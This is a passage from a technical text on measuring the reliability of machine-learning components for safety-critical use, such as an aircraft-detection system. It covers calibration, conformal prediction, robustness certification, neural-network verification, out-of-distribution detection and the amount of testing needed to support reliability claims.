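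Good calibration does not ensure good abstention. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, explains that calibration alone can't correct errors in ranking. If developers reduce all of a network's confidences by the same formula, they may become more accurate, but the same 20% of demands will still have the lowest confidence. Rabanser also shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while keeping its accuracy high. Evaluators should therefore report answer rates for each condition as well as overall, because a detector that abstains on nearly all demands in hazy conditions could still answer 95% of demands overall.

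### Confidence in language models' answers

Evaluators of language models often report accuracy together with the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's confidence in its answers. Estienne and colleagues warn against using such confidence metrics to compare systems that give different answers. These metrics evaluate confidence as a prediction that the system's own answer is correct, so the event being predicted differs between systems. One system may appear better at recognising its errors only because its errors are easier to recognise.

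The ECUAS metrics score the answer and the confidence together by averaging the expected penalty over all possible penalties for abstaining. In the strictest version, and with many possible answers, the penalty is u for a correct answer and u − ln u for a wrong one, where u is 1 minus the stated confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer is about 1.3 at 60% confidence and about 4.6 at 99%.

Estienne and colleagues tested four language models on 455 trivia questions and checked the answers by hand because automatic marking was often wrong. They measured each model's confidence in three ways: from the probability of the generated words, by asking the model whether its answer was true, and by asking it to state a probability. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show how much the choice of metric matters. Lower is better in every column.

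| Source of confidence | Error rate | ECE | AURC | Strictest ECUAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the generated words | 6.4% | 0.066 | **0.015** | **0.213** |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 6.4% | 0.053 | 0.031 | 0.449 |
| Asking for a stated probability | **5.9%** | **0.049** | 0.016 | 0.503 |

Asking for a stated probability gives the best error rate and ECE but the worst ECUAS score. Its AURC is close to that of the probability of the generated words, because AURC depends only on the order of the confidences. An evaluator using only the first three metrics might therefore choose the method whose confidence values are the worst to rely on. However, the sample contains only 27 to 29 wrong answers for this model, so the error rates differ by about two questions, and a few confident errors could dominate the last column.

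Traub and colleagues criticise the Brier score for mixing calibration with ranking, whereas Estienne and colleagues criticise AURC for leaving calibration out. Whether calibration matters depends on how the user sets the threshold. If an airline tunes it on recorded flights, only the order of the scores matters, and Estienne and colleagues accept that their metrics may not suit this case. If a pilot or another program reads "95%" as a probability, calibration matters too.

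### Conformal prediction from any score

Conformal prediction turns scores into sets of possible answers. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a procedure that works with any model. For the network, with a target error α of 1%, it has four steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is higher when label y fits input x less well, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gives to y.
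2. Collect n = 999 demands that played no part in training, and calculate the score of the correct label for each.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here this is 1,000 × 0.99, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score.
4. For each new demand, output every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.93, for example, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 7%. A demand with a 3% chance of traffic gets the set {clear}, and one with a 20% chance gets {traffic, clear}, which works much like an abstention.

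If the new demand comes from the same distribution as the other 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the ranking, so it has a 99% chance of falling within the threshold. In general, conformal coverage, the probability that the set contains the correct answer, is at least 1 − α and, if no scores are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). This guarantee holds however bad the model is, but it can fail when the mix of inputs shifts. A poor model gives larger sets, so an evaluator should also report their average size.

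The procedure can also use bare labels. An evaluator could score the rule-based detector's label 0 and the other label 1. If the rules are wrong on nine or fewer of the 999 demands, the threshold is 0 and each set contains only the detector's label. With ten errors, the threshold becomes 1 and every set contains both labels. The guarantee holds either way, but a set with both labels gives the pilot no information. A useful set requires a score that distinguishes easy demands from hard ones, and whether such a score is available again depends on the output interface.

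### How a 99% guarantee can hide poor performance

The conformal guarantee is an average over all demands. Suppose haze makes up 5% of them, and the sets contain the correct label 99.8% of the time in clear air but only 84% of the time in haze. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 99.8% + 0.05 × 84% = 99.0%, so the detector meets its target even though its sets miss the correct label on about one hazy demand in six. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) gives a similar example from medicine, where sets that are right only for the easy 90% of patients still reach 90% coverage overall.

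The rarity of aircraft causes an even worse case, since a detector that always output the set {clear} would exceed the 99% target.

Developers can reduce this problem by setting a separate threshold for each group or each correct label, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe. This takes more data. If one demand in 200 contains an aircraft, collecting 999 demands with traffic would take about 555 hours of ordinary flight. Even then, the 99% would be an average over all aircraft, in haze and in clear air. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains that no method can guarantee the same conformal coverage for every input without strong assumptions about the data.

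Braun and colleagues look for where conformal coverage falls short by training a second model to predict, from the input alone, whether the set will contain the correct answer. If coverage were 99% everywhere, no model could do better than always predicting 99%. A model that does better on data it wasn't trained on has detected conditions where coverage differs, and the size of its advantage gives a lower bound on the variation. Finding no advantage is weaker evidence, since the second model may have missed the pattern.

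The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, while a developer has only one. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky set can lead to poor coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of true coverage across calibration sets, which is a Beta distribution if no scores are equal. With 999 calibration cases and the threshold set at the 990th score, average coverage is 99%, but roughly one calibration set in 20 gives true coverage below about 98.4%. An authority that wants 99% from a particular detector therefore needs a stricter threshold or more data.

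### Distances, boxes, text and actions

For a component that estimates a number, the choice of error measure again depends on the harm. The two distance estimators described earlier had the same mean absolute error, but the one that is sometimes wrong by 2 km has a mean squared error 20 times as high, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Conformal prediction gives an interval for a number instead of a set of labels. Angelopoulos and Bates start with a model's own interval and score how far the true value lies outside it. If the model gives 900 to 1,100 metres and the threshold is 40 metres, the final interval is 860 to 1,140 metres. The interval's width matters, as set size does for labels, because an interval from zero to 10 km would nearly always contain the true distance but would be too wide to be useful.

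Object detection produces a list of boxes, and requiring the whole list to be correct would be too strict, because one missed speck would fail an otherwise perfect image. For complicated outputs, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend risk control, which limits the expected value of a chosen loss. An evaluator could define the loss as the share of aircraft without a matching box, then lower the confidence threshold for boxes until that share is small enough. Lowering the threshold also keeps more false boxes, so the evaluator should report those too.

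For generated text, confidence should apply to the meaning, not the exact wording. Suppose a transcription model assigns 40% to "two thousand feet", 35% to "2,000 feet" and 25% to "ten thousand feet". Its confidence in the most likely wording is 40%, but its confidence that the altitude is 2,000 feet is 75%. Estienne and colleagues prove that the best decision about whether to abstain depends on the total probability of all equivalent answers. Earlier researchers had found in experiments that using this total worked better. The evaluator has to decide which answers are equivalent, and a mistake changes both the error rate and the confidence.

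For control, the evaluator has to score the whole run. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend measuring both outcomes, such as success and catastrophic failure, and the process, such as how often a system breaks a constraint during the run. If a car reaches its destination after driving through two red lights, the outcome measure records a success and only the process measure records the violations.

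*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) applies conformal prediction to whole runs, so each run counts as one case however many decisions it contains. For a braking system, the evaluator could choose 999 starting situations at random, let the system act in each, and record the smallest gap to the car in front. If the tenth-smallest of these is 1.5 metres, a new run from the same distribution of starting situations has at least a 99% chance of keeping a gap of 1.5 metres or more.

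## Measuring behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Error rates, calibration and conformal coverage describe how a component behaves on inputs that resemble the test data. In open-world deployment, the component also receives inputs that differ from that data. Developers who call a component "robust" may mean that it handles any of four kinds of difference, and a good result on one kind is weak evidence about the others.

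| What changes | Example for the aircraft detector | Metric | What the metric presumes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small disturbances | Sensor noise slightly alters each pixel | Share of test images whose correct label provably survives any change up to a stated size | A small numerical change never alters the correct label | Larger changes, such as different lighting |
| Known conditions become more frequent | Haze rises from 5% to 30% of demands | Failure rate for each condition, weighted by the new mix | The rate within each condition stays the same, and someone knows the new mix | Conditions that nobody listed |
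| Known classes look different | Aircraft fly over snow, but all the recordings date from summer | Drop in performance on new recordings | The new recordings represent the new appearance | Appearances that nobody recorded |
| Kinds of input never seen | A delivery drone crosses the frame for the first time | Share of unfamiliar inputs that a monitor flags, and the estimated share of unseen types | The unfamiliar inputs in the test resemble the real ones | Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar |

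The weighted sum p = Σ qᵢ fᵢ already deals with known conditions that become more frequent. The other three rows need different methods.

### Certifying small disturbances with random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about small disturbances without needing to know how a classifier works. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a "smoothed" classifier from any existing one. To label an image, the smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of it, runs the original classifier on each copy and outputs the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white.

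Suppose the original classifier gives the most common label with a probability of at least p_A, and every other label with a probability of at most p_B. The smoothed classifier's label then stays the same for every change to the image that is shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

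The guarantee holds because shifting an image also shifts its cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the shift is small compared with σ. With two labels, the worst possible classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the shift, and even then the probability of the original label stays above one half until the shift reaches R. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius, because for any shift longer than R, some classifier with the same probabilities would switch its label.

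An evaluator needs only query access to the classifier, but may need many queries. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the evaluator can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.38. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises to 0.95.

The procedure works for the neural network, the tree ensemble and the hand-written rules, but the guarantee covers only the smoothed version. The aeroplane would therefore have to use that version, running the original classifier many times for each demand. The noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a classifier smoothed with σ = 0.25 was right about 67% of the time, and about 49% of its answers were both right and certified to a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. The loss could be worse for the aircraft detector, because noise that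 typically changes each pixel's brightness by a quarter of its range would hide an aircraft only a few pixels wide.

A certified radius of 0.58 protects against tampering with a few pixels but not against a slight change in lighting. It allows a change of 148 brightness levels out of 255 in one pixel, or about 5 levels in each of 1,000 pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and brightening all of them by 2% of the range is a change of length 7.8, about 13 times the certified radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants of the method that certify regions of other shapes.

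### Formal verification and the size of networks

Formal verification can give a similar guarantee for the original network, but the tool needs access to the network's structure and weights. The best current tools take a set of inputs, such as every image within a certain distance of a test image, and calculate limits on the values that each layer can produce. If the limits show that no input in the set can get a different label, the property is proven. If they are too loose, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

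*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools for verifying neural networks. The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of that network's properties. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the values that a network computes internally.

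A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGGNet16 properties concern changes to a single pixel. The competition also included two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT was penalised for 10 answers on other benchmarks, so its result here needs independent confirmation.

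Two of the benchmarks resemble the aircraft detector. One uses the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, on which researchers tested the early solver Reluplex. Each network has five numerical inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47, with a limit of about two minutes per question. The original solving times had ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The other benchmark uses a simplified network that finds objects in 52 × 52 pixel images, and α,β-CROWN proved 66 of its 72 properties.

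The disturbances in these proofs are often far smaller than those that occur in use. In a benchmark on indoor robots, for example, the best tools settled 99 of the 100 questions, but the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Vibration on a small aeroplane would move a camera much further.

Verification tools can also be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, yet NeuralSAT, one of the leading tools, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to output their proofs. An authority could then check a proof with separate software instead of trusting the tool that found it.

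Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round their results, so an input very close to the boundary between two labels may receive different labels on different machines. The organisers fixed one software version for checking counterexamples and did not penalise output differences of up to 0.0001. The aircraft detector's developers would have to show that the proof still holds on the onboard computer.

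### Known classes that look different

Suppose the network misses 1% of aircraft in summer recordings but 5% over snow. Snow alters nearly every pixel, so a certificate for small disturbances doesn't cover it. The evaluator can't reweight earlier results either, because they include no failure rate for snow. The usual metric is the drop in performance, here four percentage points, and measuring it requires new recordings over snow.

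A generator can partly replace the recordings. One benchmark in the competition joins two networks. The first produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the second classifies them. A verification tool can then check every amount of slant within a range, and six tools settled all 72 questions. The result applies only to images the generator can produce. A generator trained on summer flights would probably not produce realistic snow, so developers would need winter recordings to build a better one.

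### Conformal guarantees when conditions change

The conformal guarantee holds only if the calibration demands and the new demand are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A change in conditions breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, coverage was 99.8% in clear air and 84% in haze. If haze rises from 5% to 30% of demands, overall coverage falls from 99.0% to 0.70 × 99.8% + 0.30 × 84% = 95.1%, so the prediction sets omit the correct label about five times as often.

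*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each calibration score by the ratio of that kind of input's new frequency to its old one. Each hazy demand gets a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each clear one gets 0.70/0.95 = 0.74. The threshold is the score below which 99% of the total weight lies, with the new demand's weight counted as if its score were infinitely high. Hazy demands tend to have higher scores, so the threshold rises and the sets become larger. Average coverage over the new mix returns to at least 99%, although coverage in haze alone may still be below 99%.

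Weighting reduces the effective sample size, which is commonly measured as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each case. If 50 of the 999 calibration demands are hazy, the effective sample size is about 430.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that this method assumes the relationship between inputs and correct labels is unchanged, and that the new distribution doesn't depend on the earlier data. To get the weights, the evaluator usually has to estimate the new mix from unlabelled video. If the calibration data contain no snow, calculating the weight for snow would require dividing by zero. Weighting therefore helps when known conditions become more frequent, but not with kinds of input absent from the calibration data.

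Other versions relax some of these assumptions. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) allows the relationship between inputs and labels to change too, and combines old data with a sample from the new setting. *JAWS* (2022) describes a method by Barber and colleagues for unknown changes. The method uses weights fixed in advance, such as higher weights for recent demands. Its guarantee weakens as the new data differ more from the old.

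Adaptive methods adjust the target after each demand. *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model* (2024) summarises one by Gibbs and Candès that uses the past frequency of errors. A typical rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

where α is the desired error rate, αₜ is the rate used to set the threshold at step t, γ is a small step size, and eₜ is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. After an error, αₜ falls and the next sets are larger.

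This keeps the long-run error rate close to the target even if conditions keep changing, but it gives no guarantee for any particular demand. It also needs the correct answer after each demand. A program that forecasts electricity use gets that answer the next day, but the aircraft detector usually doesn't get it at all, since a pilot who got no warning may never learn that an aircraft was there. An authority might also regard changing the threshold during flight as learning in operation, which EASA does not currently intend to permit.

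### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate monitor can flag inputs that seem unlike the training data, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) lists three common scores. The simplest is the classifier's highest class probability, where a low value may indicate an unfamiliar input. The energy score combines all of a network's raw outputs into one number. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the training examples of each class, adjusted for how widely those examples are spread. The third team has no probabilities, but it could use its spot measurements to calculate a distance and run that monitor alongside the rules.

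Researchers often evaluate a monitor by its AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Another common metric is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass at the threshold where 95% of familiar inputs pass.

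Neither the AUC nor the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass at a given threshold depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose the threshold passes 95% of familiar inputs and 5% of unfamiliar ones. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUC is 0.99, which looks excellent. But if one demand in 1,000 is unfamiliar, 10,000 demands include about 10 unfamiliar ones. The monitor flags nine or ten of these along with about 500 familiar ones, so only about 2% of its flags are correct. At 360 demands an hour, the pilot would get about 18 false flags an hour.

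The result also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the test includes. Pal and colleagues point out that many benchmarks use specially selected outliers, whereas a common failure in industry involves valid situations that were rare in the training data. A monitor that can tell the sky from photographs of furniture may be unable to tell a glider from a drone. Developers could make the test more realistic by removing all balloons from the training data, treating balloons as unfamiliar in the test, and then repeating the process with gliders and helicopters. A large difference between the three results would be a reason not to rely on their average.

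### When detection cannot be learned

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper on whether any training method can make a monitor reliable. The method trains only on familiar examples, but in use the monitor receives familiar and unfamiliar inputs in unknown proportions. Detection is learnable if a single method gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable performance as the number of familiar examples grows, whichever of the permitted unfamiliar inputs appear later.

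Their first impossibility theorems show that detection is not learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. For example, suppose the detector's recordings contain many gulls, which appear as small white spots. In future use, every such spot might be a gull, or most might be a new type of drone that looks identical at the camera's resolution. The recordings are the same in both cases, so the training method produces the same monitor. If the monitor flags white spots, it performs badly in the first case, and if it doesn't, it performs badly in the second, however many gulls were recorded.

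Further theorems show that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. If the monitor is based on an ordinary fully connected network and the unfamiliar inputs are otherwise unrestricted, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of different images, but that number is so large that the theorem gives little assurance that a training set of realistic size would be enough.

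The positive results on detecting unfamiliar inputs hold only under restrictions on which inputs may appear. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images if the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the existing theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where, roughly speaking, one sample size must be enough for every case considered, from non-uniform learnability, where the required size may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform definition. These results are a good reason to keep developing monitors, but they are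 less useful to a certifying authority, which must decide how much data is enough before it knows which case it faces.

A monitor's score for the aircraft detector is therefore evidence only about the kinds of unfamiliar input tested, and any others that differ at least as clearly from familiar inputs. The developers should list the tested kinds next to the score.

### Estimating how much testing has missed

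An evaluator can estimate how often unseen types will appear without knowing what they are. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a formal definition of the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything absent from a sample. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is

M ≈ f₁/n

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types that appeared exactly once. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on the problem while trying to break German Enigma ciphers, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012).

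Suppose the testers record 10,000 encounters with other aircraft and sort them into types by aircraft, background and weather. If 40 of the encounters are of types seen only once, then an estimated 0.4% of future encounters (40/10,000) will be of types the testers never saw. To see why, imagine removing one encounter at random. The chance that its type is absent from the remaining 9,999 is exactly 40 in 10,000, and the chance that a new encounter's type is absent from the full 10,000 is nearly the same.

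The evaluator can use the estimate to bound how much unseen types add to the miss rate. If the detector misses 1% of aircraft of the types already seen, and the evaluator assumes it will miss every aircraft of an unseen type, its total miss rate is 0.996 × 1% + 0.4% ≈ 1.4%, which is still below the 2% limit. The same calculation works for all three versions. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* also applies the estimate to "interesting" items only. If 5 of the 40 single encounters involved an aircraft on a collision course, the estimate for unseen types of that kind would be 0.05%.

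The estimate is uncertain. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, for the least favourable distribution, the estimate's mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. With 10,000 encounters, this is a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, or twice the estimate. The error would normally be smaller when so few encounters are of rare types, but an authority should ask for an upper limit as well as the estimate. The estimate would be zero if no type had appeared exactly once, even though the testers might not have seen every type.

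The method assumes that encounters are independent and that conditions stay the same. If delivery drones start operating next year, the 0.4% no longer applies. Ten encounters with the same unusual aircraft on one afternoon would make its type look common, so testers should count them as one encounter.

Testers can also change the result by defining types more or less finely. Pal and colleagues divided 1,533 five-second recordings of people wearing motion sensors into 14 activities. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44 observed types, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. They calculate the "blind-spot mass", the share of actual use that falls in types with fewer than a required number of examples. When they divided the recordings even more finely and required five examples per type, the blind-spot mass was about 95%. It was also about 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis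 code, which they take as evidence that the method is general.

The agreement may instead reflect how finely they divided small samples, since 275 admissions spread over many diagnoses will leave few examples of each. Their calculations also use each type's observed share as its probability, which gives types that never appeared a probability of zero. The 95% is therefore the share of collected observations that belong to types with few examples. Evaluators should define the types before testing, ideally so that encounters of the same type are about equally difficult for the detector.

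### DARPA's SAIL-ON programme

The Good-Turing estimate covers how often something new will appear, but not how well a system will respond to it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, studied how systems respond to novelty in its programme on the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). *NovPhy* (2023) reports that the programme defines novelty as a situation that violates explicit or implicit assumptions in a system's model of the world.

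SAIL-ON separated the teams that created novelties from the teams that built systems to handle them. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists eight levels of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. For the aircraft detector, a drone would be a novel object, and a change in local traffic rules that sent aircraft along unfamiliar paths would be a rule novelty.

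*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes several metrics, including the percentage of trials in which a system correctly detects the novelty, the average number of cases it needs to do so, and its performance after the novelty appears. In one simulated mission, a system scores 1 if it detects and understands the novelty and succeeds, 0.5 if it detects the novelty but understands it only well enough to abort, and 0 if it fails. The middle score gives partial credit for a safe retreat, much as a scoring rule can rank abstaining below a correct answer but above an error.

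An evaluator could test the aircraft detector and its monitor in the same way by introducing drones halfway through a series of recorded flights. The evaluator would count the flags the monitor raises before the first drone appears, the drones that pass before it raises a flag, and the detector's misses and false alarms before and after the drones are introduced.

Results from the board game Monopoly show why detection and performance need separate measurements. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports how one system performed in tests by an independent evaluator. In each trial, the system played 100 games against three simpler programs. The evaluator introduced a novelty in one game and kept it for the rest. The novelties were of three types (CN, AN and RN), each with three levels of difficulty.

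| Novelty | Detection score | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| CN, hard | 48% | 29% |
| AN, medium | 90% | 94% |
| AN, hard | 75% | 62% |
| RN, hard | 32% | 82% |

Of the novelties in the table, the system detected hard RN novelties least often, yet it won more games with them than without any novelty. It detected hard CN novelties more often but lost most of those games. Across the nine combinations of type and difficulty, the correlation between the detection score and the share of games won is only about 0.17. Nine results are too few for a firm conclusion, but some novelties may barely affect play, while others may make a strategy fail even after the system detects them.

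There is little direct evidence on whether detection scores or certified radii predict failures in actual use. Developers could test this on supervised flights by recording both the monitor's flags and the detector's failures. For example, the network failed 21 times in the 10,000-demand trial. Suppose its monitor had flagged 500 demands, including 5 of the failures. The failure rate would be about six times as high among flagged demands (1%) as among the rest (0.17%), but the monitor would have given a pilot no warning of the other 16 failures.

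## How much testing a reliability claim needs

The hypothetical network missed one of 50 aircraft, an observed miss rate of 2%. But a detector with a true miss rate of 9% would do at least as well on a test of this size about one time in 20. The size of a test therefore limits the claim it can support, whichever metric the evaluator uses.

### The zero-failure bound

The simplest case is a test without any failures. A component with failure probability p passes n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is at most some limit p₀, the evaluator chooses n so that a component exactly at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time:

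(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀) ≈ 3/p₀

| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| Misses at most 2% of aircraft | 149 encounters |
| At most one failure in 1,000 demands | 2,995 demands |
| At most one failure in 10,000 demands | About 30,000 demands |
| At most one failure in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years |

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the component meets the limit. That probability also depends on what the evaluator knew before the test.

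A component has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in 2,000, it gets through 2,995 demands without a failure only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, it would need a rate of about one in 28,000. Evaluators can allow some failures if they plan a longer test. For a limit of one in 1,000, they need about 4,700 demands to allow one failure and 6,300 to allow two. Under the detector's evaluation plan, a version could miss up to 12 aircraft in 1,000 staged encounters and still support the 2% claim, as long as the encounters matched the mix in actual use.

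### How learned components strain the assumptions

The formula assumes independent demands from the real operational profile, a component that doesn't change, and an evaluator who notices every failure.

Video violates the first assumption because its frames are not independent. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 frames last 100 seconds and may show a single aircraft against the same sky. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) model dependence between executions with two unknown probabilities, the probability that an execution fails and the probability λ that the next one fails after a failure. If λ is 0.8, failures come in runs of five on average. A claim of one failure in 1,000 then needs about 15,000 failure-free demands, compared with 2,995 if demands were independent.

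Weighting test results by actual use can correct for a mix of test demands that differs from the mix in use, but only for conditions that the testers covered. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

Retraining a component resets its test count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a bug fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. Retraining a network can change every weight. A team could repeat 2,995 demands after each update, since they take only 8.3 hours of flight, but testing a claim of one failure in 100,000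 demands would take 832 hours each time. Replaying old recordings is no substitute if developers have added the failed clips to the training data.

Labeling errors can make a detector look more or less reliable than it is. If evaluators notice only half of all failures, they need twice as many demands to support the same claim. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect detector would appear to fail about three times in 2,995 demands and would have only a 5% chance of showing no failures. Checking each apparent failure by hand removes the false ones but doesn't reveal cases where the detector and the annotators made the same mistake, such as overlooking a distant glider in haze.

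### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

An ordinary test programme can support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. Airliners have a far stricter requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider this target reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

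In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing cannot feasibly demonstrate very low failure probabilities. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

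They also examine reliability growth models, which use the record of past failures and repairs to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in data from a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing produced less than a fourfold increase in the estimated time between failures.

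Testing faster than real time helps only some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives one input a day could reach the target in 1.3 years. A flight control program that receives ten inputs a second would still need over a million years. For the aircraft detector, more computers could replay video faster, but someone would still have to record enough different encounters.

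Littlewood and Strigini extend the argument to what an observer should believe after a perfect test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 hours will also be failure-free. An even chance of lasting a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing. Starting with a stronger belief in the system's reliability reduces the testing needed, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief. In one published example, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours must already believe, before testing, that the median is roughly a million hours.

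These arguments show that an authority could not tell from feasible tests whether a system had reached the target, not that any particular system is unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation software guidance that, for this reason, set no numerical limits on software errors. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, also recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate statistically. The standard highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at its strictest safety level.

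### Self-driving cars and 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that of human drivers, developers would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

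Other questions need far more driving, while commoner events need less:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is at most the human rate, with no events during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

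The first row is a minimum. A fleet with half the human death rate would have a 78% chance of at least one death within 275 million miles, so it would probably fail this test despite being safer. The human rate also changes (it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994), so a developer who spends a decade collecting miles may be comparing the cars with an outdated figure.

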